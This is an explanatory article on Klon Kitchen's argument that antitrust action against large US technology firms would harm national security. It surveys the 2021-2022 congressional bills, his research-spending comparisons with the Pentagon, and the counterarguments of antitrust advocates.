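# Klon Kitchen's national security argument against breaking up US Big Tech

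## Who Klon Kitchen is and where the argument appeared

Klon Kitchen is an American analyst of national security and technology. Between 2020 and 2023 he argued that America's largest technology firms give the country a strategic advantage over China, and that antitrust action aimed at their size could weaken US security. Antitrust law prohibits monopolising a market or restraining competition. At the time, members of both parties in Congress were drafting bills against these firms, known as "Big Tech". The term usually covers Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the parent of Facebook) and Microsoft, and Kitchen's spending figures also include the chipmaker Intel.

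Calling this position a case against breaking up Big Tech is slightly misleading, because most of the bills in dispute would not have broken up any company. Kitchen also did not ask Congress to put the companies above the law. In *"Big Tech" Could Be A Big Advantage*, the reprint of his best-known op-ed on the subject, he wrote that if a serious investigation showed that a company had violated antitrust law, it should answer for it.

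### From intelligence work to technology policy

Kitchen spent more than 15 years as an intelligence officer, working on counterterrorism, weapons proliferation, covert action and cyber operations, according to Beacon Global Strategies (2023), the Washington advisory firm that later hired him. He then became national security adviser to Ben Sasse, then a Republican senator from Nebraska, and staff director of a Senate banking subcommittee on national security and international trade. He also worked for Sasse on creating the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which was to draw up an American strategy for cyber conflict. His degrees are in strategy and security studies, and he is not a competition economist. In these texts he writes a good deal about Chinese espionage and defence research and very little about market shares or prices.

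Kitchen went from Sasse's office to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to The Bill Walton Show's *Klon Kitchen*. He was a senior technology research fellow there, according to the Hudson Institute's notice of a podcast debate on how the American right should respond to the power of technology companies. By October 2021 he was a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank with a stronger free-market tradition.

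Kitchen moved to Beacon later, though the bylines on his older articles can suggest otherwise. The Dispatch, the online magazine that carried his newsletter, now describes him as a managing director at Beacon even beneath an issue from October 2020. Beacon announced the appointment on 2 February 2023 and said that he had "recently joined", so the magazine must have updated its bylines afterwards. The timing matters because Beacon sells advice on public policy, government procurement and geopolitical risk, and Beacon Global Strategies' *Klon Kitchen*, the firm's profile of him, describes him as helping technology leaders. Kitchen had published nearly all of his argument a year or more before the announcement, which counts against the suspicion that a consultant's clients shaped it. Only the congressional testimony and one short article came after.

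### What Congress was considering

In October 2020 the Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee published a long report on the market power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. On 11 June 2021 a bipartisan group introduced five bills in the House (Goodkind 2021, *Congress targets tech giants Apple, Google, Amazon, and Facebook*). Senators had their own proposals. In much of the public argument, people called all of these measures a "break-up", although they would have affected a company in quite different ways.

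A break-up, which lawyers also call a structural remedy, is a forced sale or separation of part of a company. Merger limits and conduct rules leave the company whole. Merger limits restrict what it may buy, while conduct rules forbid or require certain behaviour. One conduct rule would ban self-preferencing, a platform's favouring of its own products over those of rivals who depend on the platform, as when Google puts its own maps at the top of a search page. Another would require interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's. A third would require phone makers to allow sideloading, the installation of apps from outside their own app stores.

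| Measure | Kind | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act (House) | Break-up | Let the government sue to make a platform sell a business that creates a conflict of interest | Cleared committee, then lapsed |
| Senator Josh Hawley's $100 billion proposal | Merger ban | Barred every company worth more than $100 billion from any merger or acquisition | Never left committee |
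| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act (House) | Merger limit | Made the largest platforms prove that a purchase would not harm competition | Cleared committee, then lapsed |
| ACCESS Act (House) | Conduct rule | Required platforms to let users move their data to other services | Cleared committee, then lapsed |
| American Choice and Innovation Online Act (House) and its Senate counterpart, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) | Conduct rule | Banned self-preferencing by the largest platforms | Cleared committee in each chamber, then lapsed |
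| Open App Markets Act (Senate) | Conduct rule | Opened phones to rival app stores and sideloading | Cleared committee, then lapsed |
| Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act (House) | Neither | Raised the fees that companies pay for review of large mergers | Became law in December 2022 |

Only one bill in the table is a break-up bill. Still, Kitchen had some grounds for saying that Congress was targeting size. The main platform bills did not outlaw being large, but they applied only to companies above a very high threshold, which under AICOA was $550 billion in sales or market value. A smaller company could have kept favouring its own products.

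The bills got further than most attempts to rewrite antitrust law. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved the five House bills and a sixth about where states may bring antitrust suits. The Michigan Star's *Conservative Tech Groups Slam Ex-Intelligence Officials for Defending Monopolies* counts all six. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed AICOA early in 2022, despite objections from commentators such as the columnist in Townhall's *U.S. Global Competitiveness in Tech at Stake as Congress Advances Antitrust Legislation* (2022), who thought that members of both parties had already conceded the text was not ready. Neither chamber held a floor vote on any of the main platform bills before that Congress ended in January 2023, so those bills lapsed. The fee increase and the bill on state lawsuits became law as part of a year-end spending act.

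So the outcome was what Kitchen wanted. It is hard to tell whether the security argument had much effect, since the companies were also spending heavily on lobbying and had other objections.

### The letter from twelve former officials

Others had brought the security argument to Congress before Kitchen did in this debate. On 15 September 2021 twelve former national security officials wrote to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy, asking them to pause the House bills. Axios obtained the letter and listed the signers in *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race*. They included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director; Dan Coats and John Negroponte, former directors of national intelligence; Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA; and Frances Townsend, a former White House homeland security adviser.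 Most of the others had held senior posts in the intelligence agencies or the Navy. The group had served presidents of both parties.

The officials wrote that Beijing creates and supports "national champions", companies that a government protects or supports because they serve national aims. They reasoned that an American law that restrained American giants but not Huawei, Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba would therefore hold back only one side. Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021), a post on a technology industry group's blog, quotes the harms they had in mind: damage to important research, the displacement of American leaders by foreign companies at home and abroad, and the possible loss of sensitive American data and intellectual property to Beijing.

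Their request was milder than those warnings. They asked Congress to study the national security effects of the House bills before going further. They also praised the US Innovation and Competition Act, a package of about $200 billion the Senate had passed that June to strengthen the country against China, so they were not asking Congress to leave technology to the market.

The bills' House sponsors were not persuaded. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that Facebook and Google had long made the same arguments to avoid regulation. Axios also reported that several signers had since joined the boards of organisations that received funding or work from technology firms, and that the officials had not mentioned Beijing's crackdown on its own technology giants, which was well under way. The dispute never followed party lines, and some of the sharpest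 opposition to Kitchen's view came from the right. Two conservative groups, the Internet Accountability Project and the American Principles Project, wrote to the House to criticise the officials and urge it to pass the bills.

### Kitchen's texts, 2020–2023

In October 2020, a year before the letter, Kitchen published *The New Superpowers*, an essay for a project of the journal National Affairs. It was part of a series by conservative and libertarian writers on the different kinds of power that technology companies hold. Kitchen's topic was geopolitical power, which the series treated separately from market power. He described how technology companies had come to rival states in wealth and reach, and compared the responses of three governments. In his terms, the United States engages and invests, Europe strangles its own industry with regulation and surrenders its security to foreign suppliers,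 and China "fuses and uses", a reference to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making civilian research and companies serve military needs. The essay hardly mentions antitrust, but his later argument grew out of its closing advice to conservatives, whom he asked not to let their quarrels with the companies at home destroy firms that were likely to supply the country's strategic advantage.

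Kitchen first commented on antitrust itself in *Deep Dive*, the newsletter that announced the essay (Kitchen, 2020). He reviewed the House Democrats' new report and found it too political, objecting that it had no Republican support and treated very different businesses as if they were one. But he allowed that it raised some legitimate questions, including how to apply the consumer welfare standard, the usual American test of whether conduct harms consumers, to free digital services. He also expected the Justice Department's coming case against Google to be "far more serious" than the report. He was already treating a lawsuit over one company's conduct differently from a campaign against the whole group.

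Kitchen developed the essay's closing thought into an argument about legislation in *Invoking 'Big Tech' as an accusation can endanger American security*, which The Hill published on 15 October 2021 and The Dispatch reprinted. He opened with the twelve officials' month-old letter and endorsed it. His example of a bad bill was the proposed ban on mergers by companies worth more than $100 billion. He did not name its sponsor, and he admitted that the proposal had gained little traction, which makes it a weak example of what Congress was likely to pass. The op-ed's new element was a comparison of research spending. He wrote that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Intel and Microsoft together spent $140 billion on research and development in 2020, while the Pentagon's research budget was $109 billion, and that the companies could do so because they were big.

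Kitchen published *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act Is A Mistake* in January 2022, days before the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill, known as AICOA. It is the most detailed of his texts on antitrust and the only one that goes through a bill's provisions. He added a new objection, that rules on self-preferencing, interoperability and sideloading could weaken cybersecurity. He also complained that the committee had moved its session forward by a week and released new bill text only that morning. Citing the twelve officials again, he asked it to delay and hold public hearings. He then reused the op-ed's passage on research spending and ended it by asking whether the country really needed to "dismantle" these companies, which was an odd question to ask about a bill made up of conduct rules. The reused passage also mistakenly gives the 2020 figures as "last year", which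 by then was 2021.

That October, Heritage, Kitchen's former employer, published a report on the other side of the debate. In *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, Ellis and Frederick (2022) told Congress to look past the companies' "self-serving national security arguments" and denied that Google, Apple and Amazon were national champions.

On 28 February 2023, Kitchen testified before the House science committee at a hearing on a national strategy for science and technology. The cover of his written statement, *The New Superpowers* (Kitchen, 2023), gives only his AEI affiliation, although Beacon had announced his appointment less than four weeks earlier. His opening remarks, which were partly new, named three challenges for American technology: Chinese theft, regulation by allies (above all the European Union), and a domestic debate that he thought was driven by grievance. He did not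 mention any antitrust bill. He said that national security must not be a "get out of jail free" card for companies, and that unsubstantiated political grievances must not justify action against the industry either. He closed with the op-ed's passage on the advantages of scale.

After those remarks, the written statement repeats the 2020 essay almost word for word. It still gives the companies' revenues for 2018 and still describes Amazon and Microsoft as competing for a $10 billion cloud contract that the Pentagon had cancelled in 2021. The testimony therefore adds very little as evidence. The exchange that followed, which the committee printed in *The United States, China, and the Fight for Global Leadership* (2023), is more interesting. Asked why partnerships between government, universities and industry mattered, Kitchen answered that there was "no scenario" in which the United States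 could secure its interests without a deep partnership with the private sector.

Kitchen followed his testimony within days with an article for AEI's blog. RealClearWorld had published its opening lines by 9 March as *Big Tech Matters in Competition With China* (2023), and the full text appears in the Washington Examiner as *Big Tech is a big deal in the strategic competition with China*. The article tied the testimony back to antitrust. Senator Amy Klobuchar, AICOA's lead sponsor, was about to hold another hearing on dominant platforms, and Kitchen wanted legislators to consider the contest with China before acting. He also updated the spending comparison, writing that the same six companies had spent more than $215 billion on research and development by the end of 2022, while the Pentagon had requested $112 billion for that year. By his figures, the companies' total had gone from less than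 a third above the Pentagon's to more than 90 percent above it.

Kitchen then turned to other subjects. George Mason University, where he also holds a fellowship, lists his writing from mid-2023 to July 2024. The titles concern AI, cloud computing, Chinese cyber threats and European regulation, and none concerns American antitrust. One commentary, from March 2024, deals with the deadline for companies to comply with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes conduct rules on the largest platforms. Kitchen made his case against the US bills between 2020 and 2023, before a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

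## Kitchen's case: large firms supply the technology that defence needs

Kitchen never set out his argument as a numbered proof, and no single text contains all of it. Put together from what he wrote and said between 2020 and 2023, it has five steps:

1. Artificial intelligence, quantum computing and robotics will decide which countries are secure. In CBS News' *Big tech, regulation and national security*, a podcast interview from 2022, Kitchen called them the decisive advantages of the next 20 to 30 years.
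2. Private companies do most of the work on these technologies. In the 2021 op-ed, Kitchen credited the private sector with about 75 percent of all US research and development spending.
3. Frontier research is expensive. The companies can pay for it because they are profitable, and, in the op-ed's words, "they are profitable because they are big".
4. China directs its companies through military-civil fusion, as Kitchen described in the 2020 essay, and it "won't play by these rules", as Kitchen wrote of AICOA in 2022.
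5. A law that penalises American companies for their size therefore throws away an American advantage, which Kitchen told the House science committee in 2023 would be "reckless".

The 75 percent figure is weaker support than it looks because it covers all American research, including drugs, cars and aircraft. It does not show who develops quantum computers, or whether those developers have to be large firms. Kitchen made a stronger argument in the essay, that governments are slow and cannot hire enough of the people who build such systems. He was blunter in the CBS interview, where he said the government would never "out-Google" Google. The essay also quoted Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected America's technological edge to depend heavily on partnership with industry.

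He also explained there why antitrust law should concern the Pentagon. When the military depended on jets and tanks, lawmakers could write a security exception for a narrow set of products. Such exceptions are hard to write for AI and quantum computing because these are dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves businesses and armed forces. This is plausible, but a rule about the order of search results would not obviously affect a quantum laboratory, except by reducing the profits that pay for it. Much of the argument therefore depends on the third step.

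Kitchen called the companies a likely "source of strategic advantage", though people often sum up this view with a phrase that is not his, "strategic assets". *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Albert and Haas, 2023) records a debate at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, in which the team opposing a break-up called the companies "national and strategic assets". The audience voted for the other team. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing also described American technology companies as a "key asset for America", according to *Big Tech Monopolies Endanger American Security* (2022), by the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies. The difference between an asset and a source of advantage matters because a country can normally rely on its assets, and Kitchen complained in 2020 that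 Washington could not rely on these companies.

### The spending comparison

By the op-ed's figures, the six companies spent about 1.3 times as much on research in 2020 as the Pentagon did. In the 2023 Washington Examiner article, the ratio was about 1.9, but that compares what the companies had spent with what the Pentagon had only requested, an amount Congress could raise or cut. Still, the companies' total had grown by more than half in two years, and no plausible change to the Pentagon's figure would bring it above theirs.

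Kitchen concluded that six companies could "outspend and out-innovate the U.S. government". His figures do not establish this, because they compare the companies only with the Pentagon. Other federal bodies also fund research, including NASA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, and spending does not measure innovation. The figures do show that a handful of companies have research budgets on the scale of the Pentagon's, and the Pentagon could not easily replace that money.

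Kitchen did not estimate how much of that money serves defence. The Pentagon's research budget is designed to meet military needs, while the companies also pay for phones, advertising tools and shopping software. Amazon's share of the 2020 total, about $43 billion, is the "technology and content" line in its accounts, which includes the upkeep of its online shops. Some commercial work later reaches the military, but a dollar of company research is not a substitute for a dollar of Pentagon research.

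The figures also don't show that the total would fall if the companies were smaller. The 2020 total of $140 billion was the sum of six separate budgets, which averaged about $23 billion and were each smaller than the Pentagon's. If a court had separated Instagram from Facebook, both companies could have kept doing research. Their combined spending would have dropped only if they earned less apart or lost something by no longer working together. That may well happen, but Kitchen's only evidence for it is that the leading innovators are large, which would also be true if they had grown large by innovating.

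The figures have also been misquoted. In the speech *Winning the Tech Race in an Age of Strategic Competition*, Paterson (2022), an Australian senator who credits Kitchen's influence, moved the $140 billion to 2019 and called it 70 percent of American commercial research spending. American businesses spent roughly half a trillion dollars on research that year, so the true share was under a third.

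### ITIF's argument for scale

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, supplies the economic argument that Kitchen left out. It receives money from large technology companies, including some it defends, which is a reason to look closely at its choice of examples.

ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* argues from economies of scale and scope. A research project costs about the same whether the result goes into a thousand products or a billion. A company with enormous sales can spread that cost across them, and one with many lines of business can use a discovery in several of them, so such companies can afford projects whose failure would ruin a smaller firm. ITIF accepts that many small firms might produce more patents in total, but argues that the technologies most important to security need a great deal of money in one place for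 many years, and that small firms have trouble pooling theirs.

Google's quantum computing programme is the best example, with major results in 2019 and 2024. ITIF adds that these results made it easier for smaller quantum companies to raise money. ITIF's AI examples fit less well. GPT-4, which needed more than $100 million of computing, came from OpenAI, and the $500 billion data-centre plan that ITIF cites was a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. None of these companies is among the five usually called Big Tech, although Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI. Frontier AI needs a lot of capital, but that capital doesn't necessarily have to be held by one of the existing Big Tech companies.

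ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* offers a more relevant comparison than Kitchen's. It reports that five American technology companies invested more in research in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined. But this leaves out the Chinese state's spending, which ITIF regards as a large part of the threat.

ITIF also cites historical cases. In the 1950s the Justice Department made RCA, then the world's largest consumer electronics company, give away its patents, and Japanese manufacturers took advantage of them. Under similar pressure, AT&T licensed the transistor cheaply to companies including Siemens and Ericsson. After AT&T was later broken up, its research arm, Bell Labs, declined and foreign companies came to dominate the telephone equipment market. Only the last case is a break-up. The licensing cases are closer to the conduct rules that Congress debated in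 2021, and they point to a real danger that a remedy meant for domestic rivals may help foreign ones more. It is much harder to establish whether antitrust was the main cause of any of these declines, and ITIF makes little attempt to do so.

More recently, ITIF (2026) examined how China treats American acquisitions. China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and in 2023 it delayed approval of Intel's $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower until Intel gave up. If Beijing's purpose was to hold back American technology, as ITIF believes, then Chinese officials also think that size helps. The argument is relevant again because a bipartisan group reintroduced AICOA in June 2026. Nicastro (2026) objects to the bill in *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither*.

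### Cloud computing

Kitchen made little use of cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power in remote data centres, although it seems the obvious example of a defence service that only giant firms can provide. In 2020 he mentioned the Pentagon's cloud contract only as a sign that Amazon and Microsoft were willing to work with the government. In 2023 he brought up cloud services in an argument about foreign laws, warning that European regulation could splinter the internet and leave allies poorer, and so more tempted by cheap Chinese cloud services that Beijing subsidises to get at their data.

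Bateman (2019), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the fuller case in the commentary *The Antitrust Threat to National Security*. The Pentagon's JEDI contract was for a "war cloud" that would keep working on remote battlefields under physical and electronic attack. The Pentagon found two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft. Bateman attributed this to the vast resources a company needed to build a worldwide network of hardened data centres and link them by undersea cable.

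Bateman also made an argument about intelligence that does not appear in Kitchen's texts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents. Very popular services are especially useful to intelligence agencies because they attract users from everywhere, including hostile ones. Bateman expected smaller American companies to lose users to foreign rivals such as Alibaba, which can ignore the act, and to see less of what each remaining user does.

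The JEDI example is out of date. The Pentagon cancelled that contract and in 2022 split its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These are all large companies, but relying on four suppliers is much less risky than relying on two. A break-up would not necessarily have shrunk the cloud business. Separating Amazon's cloud arm from its retail business would have kept the data centres together, in a business that then earned most of Amazon's operating profit.

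The underlying point has grown stronger since 2019, because the cloud is now the main platform for building and training frontier AI, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) in Issues in Science and Technology. The same article warns that American cloud services could be supplying China with computing power it lacks. Bateman blamed the platforms' unaccountable power for their failures against terrorist content and foreign influence campaigns, but wanted any antitrust remedy tailored to protect security.

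### Three governments and the demand to choose sides

Kitchen's account of China comes from a comparison of three governments in the 2020 essay. The United States "engages and invests" by funding research and trying to persuade companies to help, though it does not always persuade them. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and 12 engineers resigned.

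Kitchen argued that the Chinese state uses the country's universities and companies for its own purposes. He quoted a vice-president of Tsinghua University who put a military AI laboratory at the centre of the university's AI work, and he cited laws that oblige companies in China, including foreign ones, to give the state access to their data. His main corporate example was the telecommunications company Huawei, which he described as an extension of the state that wins foreign contracts with subsidised bids.

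Kitchen argues that Europe "strangles and surrenders" because it stifles its own companies with rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and then considers buying its mobile networks from Huawei because they are cheap. He complained that a start-up in a garage could never cope with the GDPR. That objection does not apply to AICOA, which did not cover small companies.

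The claim that "China won't play by these rules" is true only in a limited sense, because Beijing has cracked down on its own technology giants. New Chinese antitrust rules took effect in February 2021, and a commentary in Fortune (2021) presented them as part of China's plan to become a technology superpower and as an advantage over the United States. Kitchen granted in the CBS interview that Xi Jinping had taken steps that would hurt Chinese technology. He can still argue that Beijing can order its companies to serve the state, while Washington mostly has to rely on voluntary cooperation from American companies.

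Kitchen therefore wrote that the return of great-power competition required American technology companies "to choose sides", since they had grown powerful under the military, legal and economic protection of the United States. He also thought the Chinese market was a poor bargain, noting that about 90 percent of Chinese firms used Microsoft's operating system while about 1 percent paid for it. He wanted Washington to share more intelligence about threats and to give technology companies contracts instead of investment. He asked conservatives to reconsider their hostility to industrial policy, arguing that markets left to themselves could produce results that were unacceptable for national security.

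This is hard to reconcile with the op-ed, in which he thanked the free market for "an alignment of interests" between private profit and the common defence. If the interests were already aligned, nobody would need to tell the companies to choose. By 2021 he could reply that all six were seeking defence contracts. But a company's willingness to sell does not settle who decides how the military uses its product. In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company outside Kitchen's six, refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Wright (2026) reported in *Beware the Rise of the 'Pentagon-Silicon Complex'* that the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk and that a federal court upheld the designation. Having a leading developer at home therefore does not guarantee that a country's military can use its technology as it wants.

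### What Kitchen concedes

Kitchen criticises the companies most harshly for their work in China. He noted in the op-ed that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was its largest outside the United States, and quoted a description of it as the most important institution in the growth of Chinese AI. He accused Apple of "near-total capitulation" to Chinese demands for surveillance and data. He and Bill Drexel also wrote an article for Defense One, *Pull US AI Research Out of China*. By contrast, ITIF (2024) defended Apple against conservative criticism, saying that companies operating abroad must follow local rules.

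These criticisms weaken Kitchen's argument more than he acknowledged. If a large American research budget can help to build China's AI industry, then size is an American advantage only when the companies do the right work in the right place. Kitchen replied that such faults deserve attention but do not justify "blowing up" an industry that makes up 10.5 percent of the economy. That is fair, although most of the bills would not have done that.

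Kitchen repeated in the CBS interview that the companies should be held accountable for proven violations. He said nobody he knew wanted immunity for them, but he objected to rewriting the law to penalise one sector. Jamil Jaffer of George Mason University, who wrote the article against AICOA with him, added that the law should punish anti-competitive behaviour, not success. AICOA's sponsors could have replied that the bill does target a behaviour, self-preferencing.

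Kitchen did not say what should happen if a court finds that one of these companies has broken existing law and the government asks for a forced sale. If he would accept the sale, his security argument does not rule out a break-up after a proven violation. If he would oppose it because the company's research is too valuable, he would be using security as the "get out of jail free" card that he rejected. Bateman proposed a remedy tailored to protect security, which could avoid this dilemma, but Kitchen did not take it up.

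## The antitrust advocates' case: competition protects security better than size

Kitchen's critics think a more competitive industry would make the country safer, so they do not share his difficulty over forced sales. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman made the fullest version of their case in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), where he called the security argument against antitrust "backwards". He wanted to break up the companies by reversing past mergers and separating platforms from the businesses that compete on them. Most of the other critics defended the milder bills of 2021.

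These critics answer the general argument rather than Kitchen himself. Sitaraman's essay appeared about nine months before Kitchen's first, and a coalition's reply to the twelve former officials reached Congress three days before Kitchen's op-ed. Kitchen engaged more directly with Enjeti and Kosloff in a podcast debate, *The Realignment Ep. 22*.

### Global companies are not national champions

In a letter dated 12 October 2021, a coalition of the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other groups (the Center for Digital Democracy, Demand Progress, Public Citizen and the Revolving Door Project) told House leaders that dominant companies serve their shareholders, who want access to China. Mark Zuckerberg had asked Xi Jinping to name his daughter, and Facebook had worked on a tool to help Beijing censor its service. Google had built a censored search engine for China and dropped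 it only after employees and human rights groups protested. The coalition also quoted Lee Raymond, a former head of Exxon, who said of his own company, "I'm not a U.S. company".

Some of the advocates' examples are better than others. Amazon bought 1,500 cameras from Dahua, a Chinese firm that the US government had blacklisted over the surveillance of Uighurs. The purchase raises a serious human rights complaint, but buying cameras does not transfer American technology to China.

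Ellis and Frederick argued in their Heritage paper that "national champion" was the wrong term. Washington has nothing like the control over Google or Apple that the Chinese Communist Party has over Alibaba and Huawei, and the American companies do most of their business abroad. More than 90 percent of Facebook's monthly users lived outside the United States and Canada, and more than half of Alphabet's 2021 revenue came from abroad.

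Apple, their main example, assembled nearly all its phones and computers in China and earned almost a fifth of its revenue there. In 2017 it agreed to move Chinese users' iCloud data and the encryption keys to servers inside the country, where a state-owned company owns the data. Ellis and Frederick contrasted this with Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI after the San Bernardino terrorist attack.

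Kitchen would accept much of this, since he made similar complaints about Apple and Microsoft. He regarded the companies' ties to China as "ripe for remediation" but opposed breaking the companies up. To use those ties as an argument for a breakup, his critics have to show that size makes the ties worse.

Sitaraman argues that if a few companies dominate an industry and all of them depend on China, Beijing can put pressure on the whole industry by threatening those few. They may then lobby Washington on Beijing's behalf, perhaps without seeing it that way. Laskai and Foster, two law graduates, wrote in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2024 that something like this happened during the trade war of Donald Trump's first term. China promised American multinationals access to its market so that they would press the administration to lower tariffs. Sitaraman expects that if an industry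 had many smaller companies, some would find suppliers elsewhere or stay out of China, and they would lobby for different policies.

He admits that the opposite is possible in theory. A company with monopoly profits could afford to give up China, while small firms with thin margins might need Chinese customers to survive. He replies that the big companies are in China and want to expand there. This shows that large profits have not kept them out, but it doesn't show that smaller companies would behave better. The think tank's answer to the coalition, ITIF's *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy Regarding National Security* (2022), denies that small firms put security first more often than large ones. Its examples are Marriott and Delta, two large companies that apologised to China in 2018 for listing Taiwan as a country. Nobody in this exchange compares large technology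 companies with small ones.

Many of the ties would also survive a break-up. If Congress had forced Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple would still have assembled its phones in China. Ellis and Frederick separately proposed measures to address this, including a ban on joint ventures and research partnerships with Chinese state-owned entities. The ban would apply to companies of any size, and Kitchen could support it without giving up his argument.

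Campaigners kept making the case after the bills lapsed. In April 2025, Morgan Harper told a Senate subcommittee that the companies had become "too big to govern" and that their power threatened national security (Harper 2025, *Written Testimony of Morgan Harper*). Later that month, Haworth (2025) argued in *Don't buy what Google is selling* that monopolies do not share American interests, and urged Congress to legislate without waiting for the courts.

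### Why a monopolist may innovate less

Kitchen counted the companies' research spending, but his critics doubt that a dominant company has enough reason to turn that money into new products.

Ellis and Frederick rely on the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a company with no competitors has less incentive to innovate than a newcomer, at least while it feels safe. Suppose such a company earns $10 billion a year from a product, and a better version would earn $12 billion. The company would gain only $2 billion by launching the new version, because it replaces the old one. A newcomer that captured the same market would gain the full $12 billion. But if a rival is about to launch the better version, the incumbent could lose its $10 billion and has a strong reason to move first. Competition therefore encourages innovation both by letting newcomers in and by putting pressure on incumbents.

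The usual example is AT&T's Bell Labs. In the 1930s, when AT&T had a national telephone monopoly, an engineer there developed magnetic tape and built an answering machine. AT&T's managers suppressed the invention for more than 20 years because they feared it would lead people to make fewer calls.

But Bell Labs also produced the transistor and the photovoltaic cell, largely with money from the same monopoly, as Laskai and Foster acknowledge. The transistor did not threaten the telephone business. Arrow's argument gives a reason to expect a monopolist to neglect only inventions that compete with its own products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the broader claim that monopolies have "no reason to innovate". A military AI system would take little business from Google's search engine, so Google has no obvious motive to suppress one. A more serious problem for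 Kitchen is that Google may never build one. Ellis and Frederick expected its research to favour commercial products, such as search algorithms, over defence.

The critics also argue that large companies reduce innovation elsewhere by buying young rivals. Some purchases are "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer closes the start-up's project to remove a future competitor. Others affect innovation less directly, by leading founders to design products that a large company will want to buy. Laskai and Foster cite a University of Chicago study of purchases by Google and Facebook between 2006 and 2016. In the three years after a purchase, venture capital investment in the same field fell by 46 percent and the number of deals by 42 percent. Some of that drop may reflect timing, if Google and Facebook tended to buy when a field was already at its peak.

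The American Economic Liberties Project and its allies connected this to China by arguing that TikTok would not exist if Facebook had not killed Vine, an American short-video app, and left a gap for a Chinese company to fill. They leave out that Twitter owned Vine and closed it. Facebook had made it harder for Vine to grow, but Twitter's own decisions also contributed to its failure.

### Can smaller companies pay for the research?

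ITIF replied to the coalition that the five Big Tech companies spent $128 billion on research and development in 2020. That was more than the combined spending of all Japanese companies in an EU survey of the world's 2,500 largest research spenders, and more than a third of all Chinese research spending, public and private.

ITIF also disputed that more competition always means more innovation. Evenly matched companies may innovate to get ahead. But when one company leads, more competition can shrink the profits that followers hope to win by catching up, so they may try less hard. ITIF thought that American industries "may more closely resemble" the second pattern. The theory is reasonable, but the letter offers no evidence that search engines or app stores fit it.

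Research on company size supports Kitchen's side less than the spending totals suggest. Laskai and Foster review studies in which firms with larger research programmes obtained fewer patents per dollar and their inventions were more often improvements to existing products. They also cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI developed when its research team was small. After ChatGPT's success, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked why Microsoft had a research division at all.

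Laskai and Foster also give evidence that favors large companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that refused investment from for-profit companies, but in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, largely because computing had become so expensive. Alphabet absorbed losses of more than $500 million in 2018 at DeepMind, the AI laboratory it bought in 2014. Laskai and Foster accept that such costs could make Big Tech an engine of AI progress. Small teams can still make discoveries, but they may need a rich company to pay for the computers.

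Sitaraman answers that the separated companies would still be rich, since Facebook would have billions of users even without Instagram and WhatsApp. He also wants the government to pay for much more research in AI, robotics and quantum computing, and to create a shared pool of public data for training AI systems. Public money could support basic research with no immediate commercial use, including work that might threaten an existing company's business.

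The second answer depends on Congress, because a court that orders a company to sell a division cannot make legislators replace any research money lost as a result. Kitchen's worry would be much better founded if a break-up went ahead without that public funding.

Separate companies can also share the cost of research. In the 1980s, after Congress relaxed antitrust law to permit such cooperation, the government and 14 leading American chipmakers set up SEMATECH, a research consortium, to compete with Japan. Its founding members, however, included giants such as Intel and Hewlett-Packard. Laskai and Foster suggest the same approach for AI, quantum computing and cloud systems. Where scale gives a decisive advantage, they would even consider exempting companies from parts of antitrust law, provided that a new regulator supervised them.

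### Dependence on a few suppliers

Kitchen saw a few large companies as a source of strength. The American Economic Liberties Project and the other groups replied that monopolies "not only pool resources, they pool risk". If the government relies on one supplier, that supplier's failure becomes the government's. Sitaraman quotes Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, who said that a single national champion would concentrate "vulnerability in a single point". Chertoff was defending an antitrust case against the chip designer Qualcomm.

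The American defence industry shows what can happen when a buyer has few choices. Sitaraman cites a 2019 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The review found that 67 percent of 183 contracts for major weapons systems involved no competition, and that almost half went to a handful of firms. He expects the same in technology contracts, with higher prices and less money left for research. The comparison is imperfect because weapons makers sell mainly to governments, while Amazon and Microsoft also compete for private cloud customers. The Pentagon can benefit from that competition, unless its requirements rule out all but one or two bidders.

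A monopolist may also lack spare capacity in an emergency. Before the Second World War, the aluminium company Alcoa kept production low, which helped keep prices high. When the military suddenly needed aluminium for aircraft, it faced a severe shortage, and the government had to pay for new plants. Laskai and Foster point out that competing companies usually have some unused capacity, which a government can call on in wartime.

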